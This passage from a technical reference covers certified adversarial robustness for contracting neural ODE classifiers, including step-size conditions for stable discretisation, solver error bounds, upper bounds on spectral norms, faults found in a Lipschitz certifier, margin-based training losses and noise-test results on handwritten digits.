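Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with $dz/dt = -z$, where the gap between any two solutions shrinks as $e^{-t}$. An Euler step of size $h$ replaces $z$ with $(1-h)z$, so it multiplies the gap by $|1-h|$. The gap grows when $h > 2$, and at $h = 3$ it doubles with every step.

For a general field, let $\delta$ be the gap before the step and $\bar J$ the average Jacobian between the two states. The gap after the step is $\delta + h\bar J\delta$. If the field contracts at rate $c$ and its Jacobian has norm at most $M$, then

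$$\|\delta + h\bar J\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + 2h\,\delta^\top\bar J\delta + h^2\|\bar J\delta\|^2 \le (1 - 2hc + h^2M^2)\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

The term with $c$ comes from contraction and the term with $M^2$ from overshooting. The step is non-expansive if

$$h \le \frac{2c}{M^2}.$$

No better condition follows from $c$ and $M$ alone, because the inequality becomes an equality for a linear inward spiral. If $c = 0$, no positive step size satisfies the condition. For example, the exact flow of a pure rotation preserves distances, but Ehrhardt and colleagues show that each Euler step multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2$. With $h = 0.1$, the energy grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps.

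If the solver takes $N$ steps of size $h$, $(1 - 2hc + h^2M^2)^{N/2}$ replaces $e^{-cT}$ in the radius. In the worked example with $c = 0.5$ and $T = 2$, the exact flow gave a radius of 0.61. With $M = 2$, twenty steps of size 0.1 give a radius of 0.42, and two hundred steps of size 0.01 give 0.59.

### Gradient flows and the convex potential layer

Much longer steps are safe when the field is the negative gradient of a convex potential $V$. Let $B$ be the smoothness constant of $V$, meaning the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, and let $G = \nabla V(\tilde z) - \nabla V(z)$. By the Baillon–Haddad theorem, a result from convex analysis, $G^\top\delta \ge \|G\|^2/B$. An Euler step turns $\delta$ into $\delta - hG$, and therefore

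$$\|\delta - hG\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 - 2h\,G^\top\delta + h^2\|G\|^2 \le \|\delta\|^2 - h\left(\frac{2}{B} - h\right)\|G\|^2.$$

The gap cannot grow if $h \le 2/B$. For a potential with curvatures 1 and 9, this allows steps of up to $2/9 \approx 0.22$, whereas the general condition allows only $2/81 \approx 0.025$. The gradient condition, $h \le 2/B$, also works when $c = 0$.

Meunier and colleagues build a network layer from the longest safe step. For the potential whose gradient is $P^\top\sigma(Pz + p)$, with activation slopes between 0 and 1, $B$ is at most $\|P\|^2$. One Euler step with $h = 2/\|P\|^2$ gives the convex potential layer:

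$$z \mapsto z - \frac{2}{\|P\|^2}\,P^\top\sigma(Pz + p).$$

This layer never increases the distance between two inputs, whatever the values of $P$ and $p$, so training cannot break the bound. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, multiplying $P$ and $p$ by the same positive number leaves the layer unchanged. Meunier and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,000 layers without gradient clipping.

A step this long approximates the gradient flow poorly. Where all units are active, the exact flow would shrink a gap along the most sensitive direction of $P$ to $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its length. The layer instead reverses the gap without shortening it. This does not weaken the certificate, because the proof applies to the layer itself.

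Adding a rotation $Az$, with $A$ skew-symmetric, requires a different kind of step. Forward Euler lengthens every gap that $A$ acts on, so Meunier and colleagues apply the gradient and the rotation one after the other and use the midpoint rule for the rotation:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \left(I - \tfrac12A\right)^{-1}\left(I + \tfrac12A\right)z.$$

This matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves all distances. A CH-NODE cannot use this scheme directly because its $J$ multiplies a nonlinear gradient, so the resulting motion is not a linear rotation.

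### What a step of 0.1 can do to a CH-NODE

The earlier CH-NODE with $\gamma = 50$, $\kappa = 0.0004$ and $Q = 0$ has a rate of about 0.015. If $K$ is orthogonal, the norm of the model's Jacobian is at most $c_2\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J} \approx 50.03$. The general condition then requires a step size $h \le 2 \times 0.015/50.03^2 \approx 0.000012$, which means at least about 100,000 steps to reach $T = 1.2$.

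With $h = 0.1$, a single step can stretch distances fourfold. Near the centre of the energy landscape, where every tanh slope is 1, the Jacobian is $1.0004\,(J - 50I)$, and an Euler step multiplies a gap by

$$I + 0.10004\,(J - 50I) \approx -4.00\,I + 0.10\,J.$$

This matrix lengthens every vector by a factor of 4.0, whereas the exact flow would shrink the gap between two states to less than 1% of its original size in the same time. If $b = 0$, a state at the centre stays there, but a tiny gap between it and a nearby state grows by a factor of about 17 million in twelve steps. Larger gaps grow less because the tanh units saturate.

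The value $\gamma = 50$ is only an illustration, so the calculation does not show that the digit networks in the 2022 paper expand distances. Zakwan and colleagues left contraction-preserving discretisation schemes to future research.

The sensitivities that stayed below 1 were measured in a different experiment, on points in a plane, with a step of 0.000625, which is 160 times shorter than the step of 0.1 used for digits. The lowest sensitivity in that experiment was 0.32 over at most 16 steps, which implies a contraction rate of at least about 110 per unit of time. At that rate, an Euler step of 0.1 would multiply the gap between two solutions by about 10.

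The limit of 0.000012 is much stricter than necessary. It assumes that the gap that contracts most slowly is also the one that the Jacobian changes most. In fact, the slowest gaps lie mostly along flat directions of the energy landscape, where the Jacobian changes them far less. A better bound uses the same split of the Hessian, $\beta I + X$, that gave the contraction rate. One step then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

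$$\sqrt{(1 - h\beta\gamma)^2 + h^2\beta^2\lambda_J} \;+\; h\alpha\beta\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J}.$$

Requiring this to be at most 1 and squaring gives

$$h \le \frac{2c}{(\gamma^2 + \lambda_J)\,c_1c_2}.$$

This condition does not appear in the 2022 paper, but it uses only the curvature bounds defined there. If $J = 0$, its limit on $h$ reduces to $2/(\gamma c_2)$, the limit for a gradient flow. The general condition has $c_2^2$ where this one has $c_1c_2$, which makes the general condition stricter by a factor of $c_2/c_1$, here about 2,500. The new limit is $h \le 0.030$, or about 40 steps. With 60 steps of 0.02, distances shrink to at most 98.8% of their initial size, close to the 98.2% for the exact flow. At $h = 0.1$ the bound on one step is 4.0, so the fourfold stretch near the centre is the worst case.

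### Implicit Euler

Implicit Euler evaluates the field at the end of the step instead of the beginning:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + h f(z_{\text{new}}).$$

Let $\delta_{\text{new}}$ be the gap after the step. The gap before it was $\delta = \delta_{\text{new}} - h\,(f(\tilde z_{\text{new}}) - f(z_{\text{new}}))$. Taking the inner product with $\delta_{\text{new}}$ and applying the contraction inequality gives $\delta_{\text{new}}^\top\delta \ge (1 + hc)\|\delta_{\text{new}}\|^2$, and hence

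$$\|\delta_{\text{new}}\| \le \frac{\|\delta\|}{1 + hc}.$$

The bound holds for every step length and does not depend on $M$. In the CH-NODE example, twelve implicit steps of 0.1 shrink distances to at most 98.2% of their initial value, the same as the exact flow to three digits.

However, each step requires solving a system of nonlinear equations for the new state, and the factor $1/(1 + hc)$ assumes an exact solution. In practice, an iterative method stops when the two sides of the equation differ by at most some $\varepsilon$. By the same argument, the computed state is then within $\varepsilon/(1 + hc)$ of the exact implicit step. After twelve steps, the accumulated error is less than $12\varepsilon$, and a certificate can subtract this bound as described below.

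Meunier and colleagues tried implicit steps for convex potentials, but found that training took too long and the preliminary results were not competitive. Implicit Euler decreases the norm under a rotation, because $(I - A)z_{\text{new}} = z$ implies $\|z\|^2 = \|z_{\text{new}}\|^2 + \|Az_{\text{new}}\|^2$. They incorrectly write that it increases the norm. An implicit step is therefore safe for the certificate, although it shrinks distances between states that the midpoint rule preserves.

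### Certifying the steps or bounding the solver's error

If the solver takes the same steps for every image, the steps can be treated as layers of a discrete network, and their Lipschitz constants can be multiplied to bound that of the whole network. The certificate then doesn't depend on how accurately the steps follow the differential equation. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* takes this approach, with trainable step lengths constrained so that the whole network has Lipschitz constant 1, even if some layers expand distances.

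For example, an Euler step of length $\bar h$ with the field $\sigma(Az + b)$, where $\|A\| = 1$ and the slopes of $\sigma$ are at most 1, increases distances by a factor of at most $1 + \bar h$. A unit step along $-P^\top\sigma(Pz + p)$, where $P$ is orthogonal and the slopes of $\sigma$ are between 0.5 and 1, at least halves distances. The two steps together are therefore non-expansive if $\bar h \le 1$.

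This approach does not work with an adaptive solver, which sets its step lengths separately for each image. An image and its altered copy can go through different sequences of steps, so a bound for a fixed sequence does not apply to the pair. The certificate must instead be derived from the exact flow, with an allowance for the solver's error.

Suppose the computed final state is always within $\tau$ of the exact one, for the original image and for every altered copy that the certificate covers. Each of the two computed states can be off by $\tau$, so their distance is at most $\Lambda\|\tilde x - x\| + 2\tau$, where $\Lambda = \Lambda_{\text{enc}}e^{-cT}$ covers the encoder and the flow. With $y$ for the predicted class and $g_j$ for its computed lead over class $j$, the radius becomes

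$$r = \min_{j \ne y}\frac{1}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{g_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|} - 2\tau\right).$$

In the worked example, $g_j/\|w_y - w_j\| = 0.225$ and $\Lambda = 0.368$. A solver error of $\tau = 0.01$ lowers the certified radius from 0.61 to 0.56, and no certificate remains when $\tau$ exceeds 0.1125.

The tolerance setting of an adaptive solver is not a proven value of $\tau$. It usually limits an estimate of the error in each step, not the total error at time $T$. For forward Euler, a proven bound on the error of one step is $\varepsilon = \tfrac12h^2a$, where $a$ is the largest acceleration $\|d^2z/dt^2\|$ along the exact solutions that start from the computed states. Contraction shrinks each error during the remaining time, so the total is at most

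$$\tau = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - e^{-cT}}{1 - e^{-ch}}.$$

If $a = 2$ in the worked example, steps of 0.01 give $\tau \approx 0.013$ and a radius of 0.54. Steps of 0.001 restore the radius to 0.60.

Contraction helps in the same way when the field is slightly wrong, for instance because the computer stores the weights with fewer digits. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* proves that if two fields differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their flows differ by at most $\varepsilon t\,e^{Mt}$ at time $t$, where $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of one of the fields. For the CH-NODE with $\gamma = 50$ and $t = 1.2$, this bound contains the factor $e^{60}$, which makes it useless. Using the contraction rate $c$ instead gives a bound of $\varepsilon(1 - e^{-ct})/c$, which is less than $1.2\varepsilon$.

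### Computing the norms from above

All these conditions depend on the largest singular values of weight matrices, also called spectral norms, which power iteration can underestimate.

In a convex potential layer, underestimating $\|P\|$ makes the step too long. If the estimate is 5% too low, the layer can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of 1.22, although the certificate assumes the distance doesn't grow. Over twenty such layers, the error could reach a factor of 50. Meunier and colleagues run one power iteration per training step and 100 per layer before certification, which makes a large error unlikely but does not give an upper bound on $\|P\|$.

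Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from $G_1 = W$ and repeatedly forms $G_{t+1} = G_t^\top G_t$. Each iteration squares the singular values, so those of $G_t$ are the original ones raised to the power $2^{t-1}$. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value, and taking the matching root gives

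$$\|W\| \le \|G_t\|_F^{\,1/2^{t-1}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

For a matrix with singular values 2, 1.8 and 1, Gram iteration gives successive upper bounds of 2.87, 2.29, 2.09, 2.02 and 2.002 on the largest singular value. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the radius remains valid. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

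The repeated squaring can produce numbers outside the range that a computer can store, so the algorithm rescales the matrix at every iteration and reverses the scaling at the end. Without this reversal, the result would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound.

For a convolution, the Fourier transform replaces one huge matrix with many small ones, one for each spatial frequency. This assumes that the filter wraps around the edges of the image, but most networks pad the image with zeros instead. The norm can be calculated on a slightly larger image, with a border of zeros wide enough to keep opposite edges from interacting. The result is an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded convolution, which is part of the larger one.

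### Faults in a working certifier

Even a correct formula can give false radii if the software contains errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three faults in a certifier by Leino and co-authors, which trains discrete networks for large margins and certifies them with Lipschitz constants.

The most serious fault produced wrong Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The classifier behaved essentially as before, but the computed constants became tiny. The software then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks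 within that radius for 8,682 of these certified images. That is 86.82% of the test images, although Brau and colleagues write that the share of successful attacks was greater than 98.42%.

The software also certified any output in which all classes had the same score. The correct radius for a tie is zero, because an arbitrarily small change to the input can break it. For models trained on three image datasets, Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs that produced all-zero scores, and the software certified these at every radius. Finally, the Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights could round to exactly 0, which makes the radius infinite.

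Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The program computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, then applies the pairwise certificate to each output. It certifies a perturbation size $\varepsilon$ only if every score gap exceeds $\varepsilon\,\|w_y - w_j\|$ times the product of the norms of the earlier layers. Dafny verifies that whenever the program certifies an output, the classifier is robust at every input that could have produced it. The program stores numbers as exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors.

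The proof covers networks of dense layers with ReLU activations, not neural ODEs. A verified certifier for a CH-NODE would also need verified bounds for the solver steps. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. For example, a network usually computes its scores in floating-point arithmetic, so they can differ slightly from the exact scores.

Low-precision training can also make the certified radii too large. According to Brau and colleagues, LipNeXt, a large 1-Lipschitz network, uses reduced precision to enforce its constraint more efficiently, which makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding raised each layer's constant from 1 to 1.001 in a 100-layer network, the network's constant could reach 1.105, and its radii could be about 10% too large.

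### How to test a claimed radius

1. Identify the solver and its step length. If the certificate uses $e^{-cT}$, look for a proven error bound $\tau$. If it multiplies the constants of individual steps, check that the solver takes the same steps for every image.
2. Recompute every constant from the final weights, using methods that bound norms from above. Include the encoder and any preprocessing. If the software divides pixel values by 0.3 before the encoder, distances become 3.3 times larger, and a radius in the new units overstates the radius in the original image.
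3. Multiply the weights and biases of a linear readout by 10. All score gaps and readout norms grow tenfold, so the radii should stay the same. In a ReLU network without biases, also halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next.
4. Give the certifier an input with tied scores and check that it returns a radius of zero. A Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 should trigger an error unless the classifier really is constant.
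5. Compare the computed final states for many pairs of nearby images. If the distance between two states exceeds $\Lambda\|\tilde x - x\| + 2\tau$, the bound is wrong. For a certificate of individual steps, $\tau = 0$ and $\Lambda$ is the product of the constants of the encoder and the steps.
6. Attack the deployed classifier, with its actual solver and precision, at distances just below the claimed radius. A single successful attack disproves the certificate.

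## How to choose the contraction rate and train for large radii

A faster contraction rate lowers the classifier's Lipschitz constant, but it also shrinks the margins. For the simplest contracting equation, these effects cancel exactly, so the certified radii do not depend on the rate. Larger radii must come from the shape of the flow and the training loss.

### Why a faster rate alone does not help

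Take $dz/dt = -cz$ with a linear readout that has no biases. The final state is $e^{-cT}z(0)$, so the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$g_j = e^{-cT}\,(w_k - w_j)^\top z(0).$$

The radius formula divides this lead by $\|w_k - w_j\|\,\Lambda_{\text{enc}}\,e^{-cT}$, which cancels the factor $e^{-cT}$ in the lead. Suppose the score for class 4 would lead the score for class 9 by 2.45 without any flow, with $\|w_4 - w_9\| = 4$ and $\Lambda_{\text{enc}} = 1$. Raising $cT$ from 1 to 3 shrinks the lead from 0.90 to 0.12 but leaves the radius at 0.61.

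The rescaling that removed the quadratic term from a gradient flow works for every contracting flow. This general derivation is this reference's own. Let $dz/dt = f(z,t)$ contract at rate $c$, and define $u(t) = e^{ct}z(t)$. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = c\,u + e^{ct} f(e^{-ct}u,\,t).$$

The Jacobian of this new equation is $cI + J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at the corresponding state. Its logarithmic norm is at most $c - c = 0$, so the flow of $u$ is non-expansive. Since $z(T) = e^{-cT}u(T)$, a readout with weights $e^{-cT}W$ computes the same scores from $u(T)$ as $W$ does from $z(T)$. In the radius formula, the smaller readout weights offset the larger flow bound, so every radius stays the same. Reversing the substitution turns any non-expansive flow into one that contracts at rate $c$. With a negative $c$, the substitution also covers expanding flows.

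The argument assumes that the readout is linear with weights of any size, that the vector field can vary freely with time, and that the solver is exact. An architecture may violate the second assumption. In a CH-NODE, the substitution turns the activation $\tanh(v)$ into $e^{ct}\tanh(e^{-ct}v)$ apart from the bias, so the rescaled model is no longer a CH-NODE. The rate can therefore still affect which functions a CH-NODE learns easily.

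*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* uses the same exchange in the other direction. To prove that a neural ODE with fixed encoder and readout norms can approximate any continuous function, it adds a phase of $du/dt = u$ before and after the main flow. These phases supply the scale that the outer layers lack. The paper also reports that flows trained between norm-limited layers have larger Lipschitz constants than flows trained between unrestricted ones.

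The effect of numerical errors does depend on the rate, and a moderate rate is better. At $cT = 1$, a solver error of 0.01 lowers the example's radius by only 0.05. At $cT = 3$, the same error lowers it from 0.61 to 0.21, because the states of different classes are much closer together, and at $cT = 4$ no certificate remains. A value of $cT$ between 0 and about 1 avoids this problem. Within that range, the choice can depend on which steps the solver handles well.

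### Margins relative to the bound

A certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, multiplied by the fraction of that distance the certificate can prove. Training can increase either factor.

A large margin does not by itself imply a large robustness radius. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same colour photograph. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

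The fraction is 1 when the score difference falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. For two classes, if the gradient of the score difference has length 1 everywhere near the boundary, the score difference equals the distance to the boundary, and the certified radius equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If the score difference falls more slowly than the maximum rate, the boundary is further away than the certified radius.

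### Uneven contraction

In a contracting flow, the certificate loses most when the differences between classes shrink faster than the guaranteed rate. Consider a CH-NODE with $J = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and a quadratic energy with curvatures $c_1$ and $c_2$. Gaps shrink by $e^{-c_1T}$ along one coordinate and by $e^{-c_2T}$ along the other. If the classes differ only in the second coordinate, their margin shrinks by $e^{-c_2T}$, but the certificate must use $e^{-c_1T}$. It can prove only the fraction

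$$e^{-(c_2 - c_1)T} = q^{\,c_2/c_1 - 1}, \qquad q = e^{-c_1T},$$

of the true distance. With $q = 0.37$, a ratio $c_2/c_1$ of 1.5 leaves 61% of the distance, a ratio of 3 leaves 14%, and a ratio of 9 leaves 0.03%. If the classes differ only in the first coordinate, the certificate loses nothing.

The earlier derivation of the CH-NODE's rate also limits the loss when $J$ is not zero. Reversing the signs in that derivation shows that no gap shrinks faster than at rate $c + (c_2 - c_1)\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J}$. The distance from a state to the decision boundary cannot shrink faster than this either, so the certificate proves at least the fraction

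$$e^{-(c_2 - c_1)\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J}\;T}$$

of the true distance, measured between initial states. In the example with $\kappa = 0.0004$, $\gamma = 50$ and $T = 1.2$, this fraction is about $10^{-26}$, which guarantees nothing useful. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1.5$ it is 0.12.

Raising $\kappa$ improves the fraction only indirectly, by permitting lower damping. At a fixed $\gamma$, the loss depends on the difference $c_2 - c_1$, which stays the same when $\kappa$ rises, although the ratio $c_2/c_1$ falls.

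The unevenness cannot be removed entirely, because if $c_1 = c_2$ the energy has the same curvature everywhere and the flow is linear, so the differential equation can do no more than a matrix. The practical aim is to keep $\gamma(c_2 - c_1)T$ as small as the task allows, and to let training place the differences between classes along the slowly contracting directions. A loss that contains the certified bound encourages both, because it rises when the margin shrinks faster than the bound.

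### The distance ceiling

No training method can give two differently classified inputs radii that add up to more than the distance between them. If it did, some point on the line between the inputs would lie within both radii and need two different predictions. For example, if images of a 4 and a 9 are 2.4 apart, each can have a radius of 1.2, or one can have 2.0 and the other 0.4.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) state in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two differently classified points that are both robust at the same radius $\varepsilon$ must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. This limits certified accuracy for every architecture and every contraction rate. If the test set contains a 4 and a 9 that are 3 apart, no classifier can classify both correctly and be certified on both at 1.58, the radius Leino and colleagues used for handwritten digits.

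Using a global Lipschitz constant does not lower this ceiling. If local constants, each valid only near one input, can certify a finite set of points, then there provably exists another classifier whose single global constant certifies the same points with the same labels. The proof constructs a classifier whose score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which runs halfway between neighbouring points with different labels. However, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the available method will bound its constant tightly enough.

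### Fixing the scale before training

The scaling argument has a practical consequence: the overall size of the scores should not be left to training.

1. Build the encoder from layers that keep $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$ at or below 1.
2. Write the readout as $W = e^{cT}\,V/\|V\|$, with $V$ free, so that the whole classifier has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ of at most 1. If $c$ depends on trained weights, as in a CH-NODE, recompute it at each update and let backpropagation pass through the formula.
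3. Choose a target radius $\varepsilon$. Half the distance between typical nearest images of different classes is a sensible upper limit.
4. Train with one of the losses below, and compare certified accuracy on held-out images at several radii, including zero.

With $\Lambda = 1$, a margin of 1.4 always certifies a radius of at least $1.4/\sqrt2 \approx 0.99$, whatever the contraction rate.

### Three margin losses

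Let $M$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so $M$ is negative for a misclassified image. An image counts towards certified accuracy at $\varepsilon$ if $M$ exceeds $m = \sqrt2\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\Lambda = 1$, the required margin is $m = 0.71$.

The hinge loss measures the shortfall:

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m - M).$$

An image with $M = 0.9$ adds nothing to the loss, one with $M = 0.3$ adds 0.41, and a misclassified one with $M = -0.2$ adds 0.91. The loss has the same slope with respect to the margin for every image below the target. Training therefore raises small radii towards $\varepsilon$ but does not enlarge radii beyond it. Clean accuracy suffers if $\varepsilon$ is too large for the data, because correcting a misclassified image then counts no more than increasing the margin of a correctly classified one. The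 hinge loss also requires a fixed scale. If $\Lambda$ is free, multiplying all scores by 0.01 divides the loss by 100 without changing any prediction or radius.

Tsuzuku and colleagues use a smooth alternative, cross-entropy with an offset, which subtracts $m$ from the correct score before applying the usual classification loss. Prach and Lampert added a temperature $t$. With $y_k$ for the score of the correct class, the resulting loss is

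$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = t\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\ne k} e^{(y_j - y_k + m)/t}\Big).$$

As the temperature $t$ approaches zero, this loss becomes the hinge loss. A higher temperature evens out the images' influence on the weights. With two classes and $t = 0.1$, an image whose margin is 1 below the target has about 22,000 times as much influence as one whose margin is 1 above it. The ratio falls to 2.7 at $t = 1$ and 1.2 at $t = 5$.

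A low temperature thus concentrates training on images that are misclassified or not yet certified, while a high one keeps enlarging the margins of images that are already safe. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that larger values of $t$ raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy.

If the readout norm is fixed without the compensating factor $e^{cT}$, the contraction rate acts as a hidden temperature. The flow then multiplies all scores, and therefore $m$, by $e^{-cT}$, which affects the loss in the same way as multiplying $t$ by $e^{cT}$. Increasing $cT$ from 0 to 2 raises the effective temperature more than sevenfold.

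This may explain part of an experiment in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, which fixed the outer norms and varied the limit $\delta$ on the flow's logarithmic norm, with $T = 1$. Clean accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.7% at $\delta = 1$ to 95.7% at $\delta = -0.4$ and 90.3% at $\delta = -2$. At the same three limits, accuracy under a one-step attack that changed pixels by up to 0.12 was 15.4%, 45.8% and 41.8%, so the strongest contraction was not the most robust. Tightening the limit also changes the shape of the flow. The experiment does not separate the two effects, and its accuracies do not give certified radii.

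The third loss, from Leino and colleagues, adds an abstention class, written $\bot$, to the classifier's outputs. If $k$ is now the predicted class and $K_i$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of score $i$, the score of the new class is

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne k}\big(y_i + (K_i + K_k)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

This is the most any other class could gain on the predicted class within distance $\varepsilon$. The classifier abstains if $y_\bot$ is the highest score, so every prediction it makes is certified at $\varepsilon$. In a contracting neural ODE, the tighter pairwise constant $\|w_k - w_i\|\,\Lambda_{\text{enc}}\,e^{-cT}$ can replace $K_i + K_k$.

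Training uses cross-entropy over all the outputs, including the abstention class $\bot$, which is never the right answer. A correct but uncertified prediction therefore counts as an error, so training increases radii up to $\varepsilon$ but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Once a radius is well above $\varepsilon$, the probability of $\bot$ is negligible and enlarging the radius further hardly lowers the loss. Leino and colleagues obtained higher certified accuracy with a variant that adds cross-entropy on the original scores to $\lambda$ times the change in the output probabilities when $\bot$ is included. Increasing $\lambda$ shifts the emphasis from clean accuracy to certification at $\varepsilon$. With this approach, they reached 63% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, using discrete networks.

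The abstention score includes the computed Lipschitz bound, so training also tightens the bound by forcing the network to remove steepness that does not help classification. The remaining looseness still reduces accuracy. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that multiplying the norms of successive layers can give a loose bound, which makes the network reject more inputs than necessary.

Since the distance ceiling limits the radii of neighbouring images, Brau and colleagues describe these losses as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget. Two refinements change the allocation. The EMMA loss adapts the offset to the runner-up class, so it penalizes small radii only against the class that is close. Logit annealing reduces the influence of images whose margins are already well above the target, which leaves more capacity for the others.

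More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on small colour photographs in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, and they report gains of up to 8% from artificially generated images.

### Training against measured sensitivity

A different approach measures how strongly the flow stretches gaps at each training input and penalises the largest values. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, use the exponent

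$$\lambda_{\max}(t, z_0) = \frac1t \ln\Big\|\frac{\partial z(t)}{\partial z_0}\Big\|,$$

which is the average exponential growth rate of the fastest-growing small gap around the starting state $z_0$. If a flow contracts at rate $c$ everywhere, every exponent is at most $-c$. The difference shows how loose the flow bound is near a given input. For example, with $c = 0.5$ and $T = 2$ the certificate uses a factor of 37%, but an exponent of $-1.5$ would mean that small gaps around that input shrink to 5% or less.

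Kuehn and Wöhrer trained neural ODEs to separate two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. The largest exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary, where the flow pushes the two classes apart. A penalty on large exponents therefore acts on the directions that matter for classification, whereas a global contraction condition also restricts the flow at states that no input reaches.

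The penalty averages $\max(\lambda_{\max}, 0.05)$ over the training points, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the exponent measured from time 0 to $T_1$. When $T_1$ covered the whole integration time of 10, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the classification regions hardly changed because the trajectories became shorter and the trainable readout compensated, illustrating the scaling argument. Penalising only the early phase, up to $T_1 = 2$, changed the flow. The band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary widened while the classifier still separated the data. The early penalty also takes less compute, because the compute needed for its gradients grows with the square of $T_1$.

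Kuehn and Wöhrer interpret the wider band as greater robustness, since it makes confident mistakes near the boundary less likely. But the radius depends on where the boundary is, and a wider band does not by itself move the boundary away from the data. The exponent also describes only infinitesimal perturbations, so the penalty may improve the trained flow but does not certify a radius. So far the method has been tried only in two dimensions.

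### Signs of a bad choice

Collapsed final states indicate too much contraction. It is useful to compare the distance between the final states of different classes with the solver's error and the rounding error. Standard 32-bit numbers have a relative precision of about $10^{-7}$. If the final states have a size of about 1, initial differences of about that size are lost to rounding once the flow has shrunk them by a factor of more than $e^{16}$, and no readout can recover them.

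If the readout weights grow as the contraction rate $c$ increases, training is undoing the contraction. When $\|W\|$ grows as fast as $e^{cT}$, the product $\|W\|e^{-cT}$ stays constant and the higher rate gives no benefit. If the readout norm is fixed, the encoder can compensate in the same way, so $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$ needs monitoring too.

High clean accuracy with radii near zero has two possible causes, and an attack can help distinguish them. If small perturbations succeed, the boundary is close to the data, and the remedy is a larger $\varepsilon$ or a higher temperature. If even strong attacks succeed only with perturbations far larger than the certified radii, the bound is probably loose, and it is better to reduce $\gamma(c_2 - c_1)T$ or tighten the encoder's constant than to raise $c$.

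Low clean accuracy is not evidence of large certified radii. With 8 layers, the CH-NODE of Zakwan and colleagues classified 89.0% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 97.3% for a residual network. Without certified radii for both networks, we cannot tell whether the CH-NODE's lower accuracy came with larger radii or only with a flow that contracts in the wrong directions.

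## What noise and attack tests have shown

On small greyscale images, neural ODEs designed or trained to contract have kept more of their accuracy under noise and simple attacks than unconstrained ones. These experiments report no certified radii, and the earliest ones include no adversarial attacks.

### Six points in the plane

In 2022 Zakwan and colleagues trained a CH-NODE with constant weights and an unconstrained neural ODE to separate three red points from three blue ones. They then drew a disc around each training point, followed the discs through each model's flow, and searched for the largest radius at which the model classified every point in every disc correctly. That radius was 0.7 for the CH-NODE and 0.21 for the unconstrained model, whose flow stretched the discs around the middle blue points into a long shape that crossed the dividing line.

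These radii are probably close to the true distances to the decision boundary, because a computer can sample a two-dimensional disc densely, but they are not proven bounds. They describe one trained model of each kind. Many different boundaries fit six points, so the example shows that training with a contracting flow can produce a boundary farther from the points, but not how often it does.

### Digits with random noise

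Zakwan and colleagues compared the CH-NODE with a residual network (ResNet) and the undamped Hamiltonian network (H-DNN) on handwritten digits. They tested the networks with Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Each accuracy under noise is a percentage averaged over ten corrupted copies of the 10,000 test images.

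| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, variance 0.05 | Gaussian, variance 0.2 | Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ResNet | 97.01 | 63.00 | 52.56 | 42.02 |
| 4 | H-DNN | 94.60 | 31.12 | 26.65 | 23.83 |
| 4 | CH-NODE | 92.38 | 81.30 | 77.69 | 63.84 |
| 8 | ResNet | 97.28 | 32.99 | 30.56 | 28.11 |
| 8 | H-DNN | 95.17 | 60.80 | 49.88 | 45.62 |
| 8 | CH-NODE | 89.01 | 86.33 | 81.85 | 72.18 |
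| 12 | ResNet | 96.86 | 39.13 | 34.04 | 29.80 |
| 12 | H-DNN | 95.23 | 26.79 | 23.53 | 22.75 |
| 12 | CH-NODE | 89.76 | 85.68 | 80.97 | 72.82 |

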